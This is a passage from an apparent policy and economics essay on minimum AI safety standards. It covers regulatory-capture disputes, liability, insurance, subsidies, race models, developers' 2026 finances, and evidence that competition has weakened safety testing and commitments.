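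Developers of open-weight models have a complaint that doesn't depend on their size. Anderljung and colleagues would have developers monitor a model after release for new dangers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do that and can block any misuse it discovers. A developer that has published its weights can do neither for the copies, so a strict version of the rule would ban its way of doing business. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Supporters of such a rule reply that it burdens open models more because they carry an extra danger, since nobody can recall them. That is a sound reason for the rule, but the rule would also serve the commercial interest of closed developers, so a legislator can't use the safety argument to rule out a commercial motive,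 or the reverse.

### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

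Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing by harming them. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

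The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, because a law cannot raise costs for a company that pays nothing under it. But startups that buy Claude are different businesses from startups that train rival models, and Anthropic's interest in the first group is little evidence of how it would treat the second. The exemption also does not help a rival that earns slightly more than the limit.

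Exempting small developers also creates a problem for the floor, because wider exemptions leave more of the market uncovered. The floor is meant to bind sellers who undercut careful developers on price, but some of those sellers may earn less than the revenue limit. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have also long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

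Sacks returned to the subject after Amodei's essay of November 2026, arguing that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can spread over a single family of models. A business that adapts dozens of small models for its own use would have to pay for each one if each counted as a new model. This is a strong objection to a law that covers every model, but a weak one to the law Amodei says he wants, which would cover only the most capable. Some of Amodei's proposals would also slow the leading companies most. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The company with the best model has the most to lose from waiting.

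### Judging the rule apart from its sponsors

The evidence about motive is mostly circumstantial. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead. But Altman asked for licences in 2023, long before the price cuts, and models have since become more capable, which would also explain louder warnings.

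Others accuse Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was, and he thought business interests had influenced it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic then promised to revise the draft.

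Capture theory lets critics accuse a company of selfishness whether it supports a strict rule that its rivals can't afford or a mild one that prevents something worse. If support for either counts as proof of selfishness, we can learn very little about a company's reasons from its support for a bill.

The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and LeCun's employer was giving away open-weight models when he made his charge. Joe Lonsdale's criticism is more persuasive because he has invested in Anthropic and would profit if the law protected it. *AI Safety or Market Control?*, in Open Magazine, reports his warning that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly. His warning is still a prediction, offered as an investor's opinion.

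Some critics accept the case for regulation but object to letting AI companies write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He objects to putting the industry in charge of its own restraint, even if Amodei's concern is genuine, because Anthropic is winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both writers see a company's self-interest as a reason for someone else to draft the law and check its details. Whether a rule shuts out competitors depends on what it costs small firms and whom it covers, and even a sincere sponsor could get both wrong.

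## The case for other instruments: customers, liability, subsidies and limits on speed

Some opponents of a safety floor fear that it would protect established firms. Others think that customers already pay developers to make models safe. Still others agree that the market falls short but would rather make developers pay for harm, fund safety work directly, limit the speed of development or prepare society for dangerous models. Like a floor, each of these approaches has to work when a low-cost rival sets the price, perhaps from abroad and with open weights.

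### Customers who pay for safety

Many people use AI through another business, such as a travel agency that runs its customer chat on a developer's model. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a mathematical model of this case, with one developer and several competing business customers. Events run in a fixed order:

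1. The developer decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every customer.
2. Each customer bargains with the developer over a fee.
3. Each customer decides how much extra safety training to do for its own use.
4. The customers compete for sales.

Accidents cost the developer nothing directly. It gains from safety only because customers who expect fewer accidents will pay a higher fee.

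Competition among the customers generally helps safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profit.

The developer may still do too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some extra training would cost the developer 30 and save each of ten agencies 5. The training is worth doing because it saves 50 in total. But if the developer and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the developer can raise its fees by only half the saving, or 25, so it doesn't do the training. Each agency could pay 1 more, which would cover the cost of the training, and still come out ahead, but each bargains alone.

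In an appendix, Tsoy adds rival developers, possible entrants and open-weight models, all of which lower fees by giving customers a better alternative. Suppose a competing offer lets each agency bargain its fee down by 3. The developer loses 30, but the extra training would still add 25 to its fees, as before. Tsoy concludes that competition lowers developers' fees without changing how much they invest in safety. Cheaper computing raises that investment, because customers use the model more and so have more accidents to avoid.

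If Tsoy is right, the price cuts of 2026 cost developers money without making them less careful. That conclusion depends on three conditions.

For customers to secure safety by bargaining, they must know how safe the AI model is. They do in Tsoy's economic model, unlike the buyers in Shapiro's. The developer must also stay in business, and Tsoy notes that if customers can switch freely, developers undercut each other until they earn nothing and leave the market. Finally, customers must stay with a developer that does safety training. Those that move to an open-weight model have to rely on their own training, and Tsoy finds that they generally end up with less safety overall.

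Tsoy gives no evidence about what customers choose, but *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers some. It argues that the use of AI in some fields lags decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason. It also describes Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Buyers may care about safety and still be unable to judge it from a seller's tests.

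Tsoy's results also give little reason to fear a moderate floor. A floor below what customers already demand changes nothing, and a higher one increases safety work, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, who modelled a single customer, found that a weak rule can backfire.) These results concern everyday errors such as bad advice or abusive language. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, the main reason for proposing a floor.

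### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to protect people who aren't its customers. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of doing $500 million of damage to outsiders. A developer liable for all of it would lose $5 million a year on average. A safeguard that halves the chance would save it $2.5 million a year. The developer would therefore buy the safeguard for $2 million, even if no official knew which safeguard works best.

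This fails if the damage is more than the company can pay. A developer with only $100 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. The safeguard now saves it only $0.5 million, so it won't spend the $2 million the safeguard costs. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A price war that drains companies' reserves would make more of them judgment-proof.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could pay a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many startups probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from investors. These judgments rest on company finances from 2025, which change quickly in this industry. Trout was surprised to conclude that a shortage of assets isn't the main problem. The race for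 market share matters at least as much, because preventing a rare disaster wins a company few customers. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

Liability also fails if nobody can trace the harm. Trout accepts that courts struggle with damage that is spread thinly over many people or has no clear causal chain. If a criminal attacks a hospital with a private copy of an open-weight model, the hospital may never learn which model the criminal used. Even if it does, it may have to sue a developer in another country.

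A price war could also weaken the legal standard of care. Where companies are liable only for negligence, courts in practice compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every developer tests less, each one's testing looks normal. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

Compulsory insurance is meant to cover harm that companies can't pay for themselves. The developer pays an annual premium that rises with the risk. Insurers can also inspect a company or refuse to cover it. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power stations and uses their findings to set premiums. But insurance makes companies less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh that effect.

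Trout would require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance, each with about $2 billion or more in coverage, and only for named catastrophes. They couldn't insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. The developers would jointly own a single insurer or, failing that, the government would force insurance companies to form a pool. A single insurer could invest in safety research without losing its newly safer clients to a cheaper competitor.

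The insurance would be expensive. After talking with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6% to 10% of the amount covered for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and few offers above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of coverage would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Insurers would also have little past data. Trout argues that they have priced known dangers, such as large cyberattacks, fairly well but have failed badly on dangers nobody had considered, such as long pandemic lockdowns. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

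This insurance requirement would do little about low-cost rivals. Like a minimum standard that didn't cover them, it would widen the price gap, because a competitor a few months behind the frontier would not have to buy the insurance. Trout suggests that if the rule covered smaller developers, the amount of insurance could grow with their activity, but a foreign developer could still ignore the rule.

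Liability for business customers reaches further, because the travel agency pays for its chatbot's mistakes whether the model came from San Francisco or Beijing. Tsoy also finds that dividing a given liability between developer and customers doesn't affect how much they spend on safety, because the developer passes its share on through higher fees. Customer liability can therefore cover everyday errors by cheap foreign models, but not a criminal who runs such a model himself.

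### Paying for safety work

Governments could also pay for safety work. Trout expects companies to do too little of it, because much of it produces ideas that rivals can copy and the costs come before any benefit. These are also the usual reasons for public research grants.

In the ten-agency example, the developer would not spend 30 to raise its fees by 25. A subsidy of 6 cuts its cost to 24, so it does the work, and the agencies and the developer together gain far more than the subsidy costs. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the same companies could fund part of the subsidy. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that Jensen and colleagues (2023) have modelled safety subsidies together with the price of computing power.

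A subsidy can easily go to the wrong company. Tsoy finds that if customers still do some safety training of their own, subsidising the developer only shifts work from them to the developer, without increasing the total. The government should then subsidise the customers instead. Subsidies may also be hard to target because, as Trout points out, safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product improvements. A company could claim money for making its chatbot more accurate, which it would have done anyway.

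Publicly funded research suits a market with low-cost rivals better than subsidies to particular companies. Anyone can use published results, including small startups and Chinese developers, and nobody's costs go up. This avoids the entrenchment that critics of minimum standards fear. But developers can still save money by leaving out safeguards, however good the published research is.

### Limits on speed

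Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that safety audits do not address a main cause of danger, which is that every developer gains by being first. In Gan's model, three developers divide their computing power between serving customers, research into more capable models and safety research. The model runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so slower development usually makes later models less dangerous. The first developer to reach the end point has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

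Each developer has to decide whether one more month of delay is worth the reduction in risk. A racing developer accepts the delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly rates of catastrophe added together, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. If one rule sets the same pace for all three, none of them can gain a head start and they bear the risk together. The threshold then falls to r, or 0.25%, and much more delay becomes worthwhile.

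| Case | Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Three developers race with more safety work | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| One developer slows down alone | 5% | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 5% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

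Raising every developer's safety share to 25% lowers the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, but the developers respond by racing harder. Adding a common rule on research pace lowers the chance to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects audits like those in the White House accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, to reduce risk without changing what each developer gains by racing. Faster racing also offsets part of the benefit of better safety science. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but because the developers speed up, it falls only to 66%.

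These inputs are assumptions. The 75% starting risk and the 18-month length of a full-speed race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and chooses κ to produce that result. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although they don't assume a full-speed race.

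The model probably overstates how far developers would cancel out extra safety work. Once they put 25% of their computing power into safety and 75% into capability research, they have none left for customers. Gan leaves out revenue, which a real developer needs. The best result also requires an extreme rule, under which research would nearly stop and the period would last 69 months instead of 18. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would reduce the risk to 47%, not much better than the 25% safety share alone.

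Low-cost rivals could intensify the race or weaken it. In Gan's model, a fourth full competitor raises the risk to 81%, while halving the effect of a head start lowers it to 49%. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all of them would choose the slow pace, which would end the race. Actual open releases come late and leave out private research, so they would achieve only part of this.

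The model leaves out foreign rivals and prices. A speed limit on American developers alone would face the same problem as a slowdown by a single developer, which achieves 27% of the gain from a common rule.

### Preparing for models that nobody controls

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* for a broad set of defences against AI risks, with more attention to resilience, which they call the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a hospital with offline backups and a rehearsed plan for working on paper can survive an attack on its computers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an earlier case for this approach, contrasting it with the usual focus on changing how developers build and release dangerous capabilities.

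Cheap open-weight models are the best argument for resilience. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that some developers release models without safeguards and that users can cheaply strip safeguards from others, especially open-weight ones. A hospital's backups protect it regardless of which model an attacker used or the model's price. Cheap models also help defenders, because a model that can find a weakness in a computer system can help the owner fix it.

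Building resilience also avoids giving officials power over releases. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes the drawbacks of such powers and discusses ways to become more resilient without them. It acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

But the people at risk pay the cost. If a developer saves $1 million by dropping a safeguard and thousands of hospitals then spend more on security, the developer has no reason to restore it. A safeguard in one model may also cost far less than protecting every possible victim, as long as criminals can't easily switch to a model without it. And some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are much harder to recover from than a computer attack.

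Defences also take years to build, while low-cost models can follow frontier models within months. A minimum standard that delayed the most dangerous models would give hospitals more time to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues don't offer resilience as a substitute for other safety work.

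## Do profits pay for AI safety work?

Supporters and critics of minimum safety standards first disagree about whether developers' profit margins pay for safety work. Supporters assume they do, so they expect price cuts to lead to less testing. Critics reply that investors or customers pay for safety work, so a price war need not affect it. Until October 2026 neither side had much evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic published no accounts. Anthropic then filed a prospectus for a stock market listing, and reporters have obtained many of OpenAI's figures.

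### What the two companies earn

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI is much further from profit, having lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The table gives each company's adjusted result, which for Anthropic leaves out share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' gifts to charity.

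| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April to June | $11.6 billion | about $2.2 billion profit | 19% |
| Anthropic | July to September | $17.0 billion | about $2.5 billion profit | 15% |
| OpenAI | April to June | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss | −150% |
| OpenAI | July to September | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss | −109% |

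The revenue figures are not quite comparable. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts the sale as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI sometimes counts only the share it receives from a partner.

Price cuts explain only part of Anthropic's slide into loss. The company estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In the amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, the extra $600 million would have raised the adjusted margin from 15% to about 18%. They would probably have bought less, so three points is an upper estimate.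 But the quarter ended eight days after the cheaper Opus 5.5 went on sale, so most of the effect of that price cut will appear in later accounts.

Lower prices seem to have helped OpenAI. Dina relays a Bloomberg report that credits the company's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents. Revenue rose almost 50% in a quarter, while the loss grew much more slowly.

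OpenAI and Anthropic appear to keep roughly 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve their customers. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter, up from 33% a year earlier, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. That was already below its 2025 average of 42%, reported by 张 (2026) in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, before the price cuts of July. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's margin at about 44% in the second quarter, using data on computing costs from before the public filing. The filing does not settle the figure, because although Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing in the third quarter, that spending includes more than the cost of serving customers, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

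In the first quarter OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development, almost four times its $2.2 billion gross profit.

### Profit, capital and customers

A loss-making developer has no rent to spend on safety work. That rules out the simplest version of the price-cut argument for OpenAI, and for Anthropic during most of its history. Anthropic's adjusted margin was negative in every quarter before the spring of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

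Investors have been paying instead. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It could do so because a funding round had lifted its cash and securities to more than $73 billion by the end of March. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If it employed 500 people on safety at $1 million each a year, their annual cost would be less than 0.4% of that money. Computing power for tests would add to the bill, but a company with this much cash does not have to fire its testers because a rival halved its prices.

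However, investors provide money because they expect later profits, so price competition can still reduce the safety budget, though more slowly. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. It also estimated that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if the margin stayed below 35%. If a price war convinced investors that margins would never recover, they could therefore stop providing the capital that now pays for everything, including safety work.

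That had not happened by late October. After a summer of price cuts, the media reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

Customers are the remaining source, and there is little sign that they pay extra for safety. Many are trying to spend less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a "sticker shock phase" among American companies and cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 firms in which AI had not delivered the value expected of it. A few buyers do have the bargaining power that Tsoy's model requires, since Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, but they could use it to demand a discount just as well as better testing.

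Some safeguards annoy customers, and Anthropic used fewer interruptions as a selling point when it and OpenAI released new models at the start of September. It advertised that its models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI warned that its own safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work. Interruptions can fall because a filter gets better at telling legitimate questions from dangerous ones, or because it lets more dangerous ones through, and the percentages don't distinguish the two.

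### Safety that costs sales

Besides paying testers, a developer loses sales when it delays a release, refuses a request or closes a customer's account for safety reasons. A developer with a large bank balance can absorb these losses but still has a financial reason to avoid them.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Some of those customers broke commercial terms and threatened nobody, so not all of this revenue counts as a cost of safety. Still, the total is about three times the revenue lost to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters.

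Delay has also become more expensive. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic had signed seven large contracts for computing power worth $630 billion, about 70% of it non-cancellable. In the November amendment, its total commitments had reached $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If the company held back a model for three months of extra tests, it would still have to pay for the machines it had reserved, whereas an ordinary software company could wait at much lower cost.

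Even if investors' money keeps a safety department fully staffed, a price war can lead managers to overrule it more often, because every refusal or delay loses sales that the company needs to pay its bills.

### Budgets that nobody can check

The published figures contain almost no information about safety spending. Sacra's detailed breakdown of the Anthropic filing covers computing costs, customer numbers and share-based charges, but gives no amount for safety. The reported OpenAI accounts combine all research into one total, so outsiders can't tell how much was spent on making models more capable and how much on finding out what they might do.

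A company's pledge of resources for safety work can't replace accounts of what it actually provides. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. At the time, the company was not short of investors and Chinese rivals had not yet undercut its prices, but its managers had other uses for the chips.

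Staff numbers would be easier to publish than spending, but they are also misleading. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. Many of them improve the model's behaviour, and the same work can make a chatbot both safer and more pleasant to use. A company could also double its reported safety staff by changing job titles.

### Signs that competition lowered safety effort

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards they require. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

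The reasoning behind the clause is that withholding a dangerous ability protects few people if it is already available elsewhere. Low-cost open-weight models make that situation more likely, since one careless release can make the ability permanently available to anyone. Low-cost rivals could therefore lower safety standards at the frontier even if they don't reduce anyone's profit margins. The clause permits such a reduction but does not show that one has happened.

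Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development if its models outgrew its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. The post quotes Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer if the others continued.

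This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety promise because of competition. It closely fits the race argument of Askell and colleagues but is poor evidence for the argument about margins, because Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the month it withdrew it. The price war had not started by then either.

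Anthropic repeats the position to investors in its filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research. Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty allows the company to sacrifice profit for safety but does not specify how much.

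In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing insiders, that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. The insiders blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts may be true, and a shorter test is not always worse, but some dangerous abilities only show up after weeks of probing or after someone retrains the model to bring them out.

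Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026 after less than a year, gave a similar account of the pressure. According to The State of AI, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Coxon gave no example of a test that the company dropped.

In each of these cases the pressure came from rivals' speed or abilities, and nearly all of the cases predate the price cuts of July 2026. A legal minimum might still help, since it would bind the rivals too, but the case for it would then rest on this competition and would hold even if prices went back up.

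### A cheap developer that gave up performance

Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, charges low prices but still gave up some of its new model's ability to limit misuse, contrary to what the margin argument predicts. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Paying customers such as security firms would have liked the stronger hacking ability.

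Moonshot gave up little by filtering. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtered one was still far better at hacking. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can now try to train the missing knowledge back in. The release also came six weeks after the American advisory on distillation named Moonshot, which gave the company a reason to look responsible that was unrelated to its customers. But the example disproves the strong claim that a low-cost seller can't afford safety measures.

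The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade the leading developers for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, the panel judged eight companies on 35 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous abilities and publish the results.

| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|
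| Anthropic | C+ | Loss-making |
| OpenAI | C+ | Loss-making |
| Google DeepMind | C | Part of a highly profitable group |
| xAI | D | Loss-making |
| Z.ai | D | Loss-making |
| Meta | D | Part of a highly profitable group |
| DeepSeek | D | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Part of a profitable group |

Developers with higher prices generally got better grades than cheaper ones, as supporters of the margin argument would expect. But current profit predicts the grades poorly. The two companies with the highest grades were losing money. One of them, OpenAI, lost about $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Meta, one of the most profitable companies in the world, got the same grade as Z.ai, whose losses far exceeded its revenue.

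Companies score higher on the index for publishing safety documents, but a Chinese developer that answers to its own regulators may see little reason to publish a safety framework in English. Eight companies are also too few to separate the effect of money from that of nationality, founders' beliefs or the habit of releasing weights. The grades can't show whether any of these companies would do more safety work if its profit margin were wider.

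### Airlines and banks

Economists have had longer to study this question in industries where accidents and failures are easier to count. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before, because crashes also lower profits and same-year figures could confuse cause and effect. After accounting for how much each airline flew, she found that a margin five percentage points higher was associated with roughly 5% fewer accidents the following year. The link was strongest among smaller airlines.

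So thin margins were associated with worse safety, but the effect was moderate. Nobody knows whether AI follows the same pattern, but if it did, the four-point fall in Anthropic's adjusted margin would mean about 4% more accidents. The main concern would be very small developers, which have less cash to fall back on.

Devra Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986), however, found no clear link between profits and safety. Accident rates also kept falling after 1978, when Congress let American airlines choose their routes and fares and ticket prices dropped. Federal safety rules stayed in force, which may be why cheaper tickets did no visible harm. But Rose's airlines were subject to the same rules and their margins still mattered for safety, so a legal minimum can limit the damage from thin margins without removing the link.

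Banking is a closer parallel for harm to outsiders. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is valuable when competition is limited, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. Suppose a charter is worth 10 in future profits, and the owners can take a gamble, mostly with other people's money, that has an even chance of earning them 8 or bankrupting the bank. If the bank fails, the government's deposit insurance repays the customers. On average the owners would gain 4 and lose 5, so they decline. If new competitors cut the charter's value to 5, the owners would gain 4 and lose only 2.5, so they take the gamble.

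Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested this idea on about 150 of the largest American bank holding companies, using data from the early 1970s to 1986. States relaxed their limits on branch locations at different times, which let him see the effect of extra competition. He used the ratio of the market value of each bank's assets to their book value, because a valuable charter raises only the market value. The ratio fell where states relaxed the rules. Banks with lower ratios held less capital to absorb losses and paid more interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that lenders thought them riskier.

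John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló challenged Keeley's result in 2005. They argued that competition also makes loans cheaper, so borrowers are less likely to go bankrupt, which makes banks safer. Which effect is stronger varies between banking markets.

For AI developers, the equivalent of the charter is the company's valuation. Anthropic's rose from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion during the price war, so its owners had more to lose from a disaster. By Keeley's reasoning, the price cuts had not made Anthropic more reckless by October. But a bank can keep its charter by staying solvent, while a frontier developer has to stay ahead of its rivals to keep its valuation. If investors would desert a company that fell six months behind, a high valuation is also a reason to take risks. It discourages the kind of carelessness that leads to scandal, but it does not discourage rushing.

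### How to find out

Developers could settle much of this by publishing, for each release, the number of days between the end of training and the launch, the staff time and computing power they spent on safety tests, and the number of times managers overruled their testers. Spending alone would be a misleading measure, because automated tests may cost less and find more. An outside evaluator could check the quality of the testing directly by training a known dangerous behaviour into a copy of a model and recording how often the developer's testers find it.

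The price cuts of 2026 provide a natural experiment because they hit some companies harder than others. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months from usage charges, which fall with token prices. OpenAI earned about 60% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions early in the year, according to 张, and its main plan has cost $20 a month since February 2023. Researchers could compare testing at the two companies before and after July 2026, and add Google and Meta, whose other businesses shield them from token prices.

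If profit margins pay for safety, testing should have shrunk most at Anthropic. If investors pay for it, testing should rise after funding rounds, fall when capital is scarce, and change little with prices. If the race between companies matters most, each company should shorten its tests whenever a rival is about to release a better model, including Google, which has the money to wait.

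## What a minimum standard does to quality, prices and entry

A minimum safety standard would affect which AI models are on sale, what they cost and which companies can afford to sell them, whether or not profits pay for safety work. Economists have modelled these effects since the 1970s, usually for ordinary goods such as used cars. Their results range from gains for every buyer to a monopoly, mainly because the economic models make different assumptions about what buyers can see and how sellers compete.

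### Buyers who cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can destroy a market even when every sale would benefit both sides. In round numbers, his used-car example has 90 owners, who value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $3,000. Buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so all 90 cars should change hands. But only the owner knows how good a car is.

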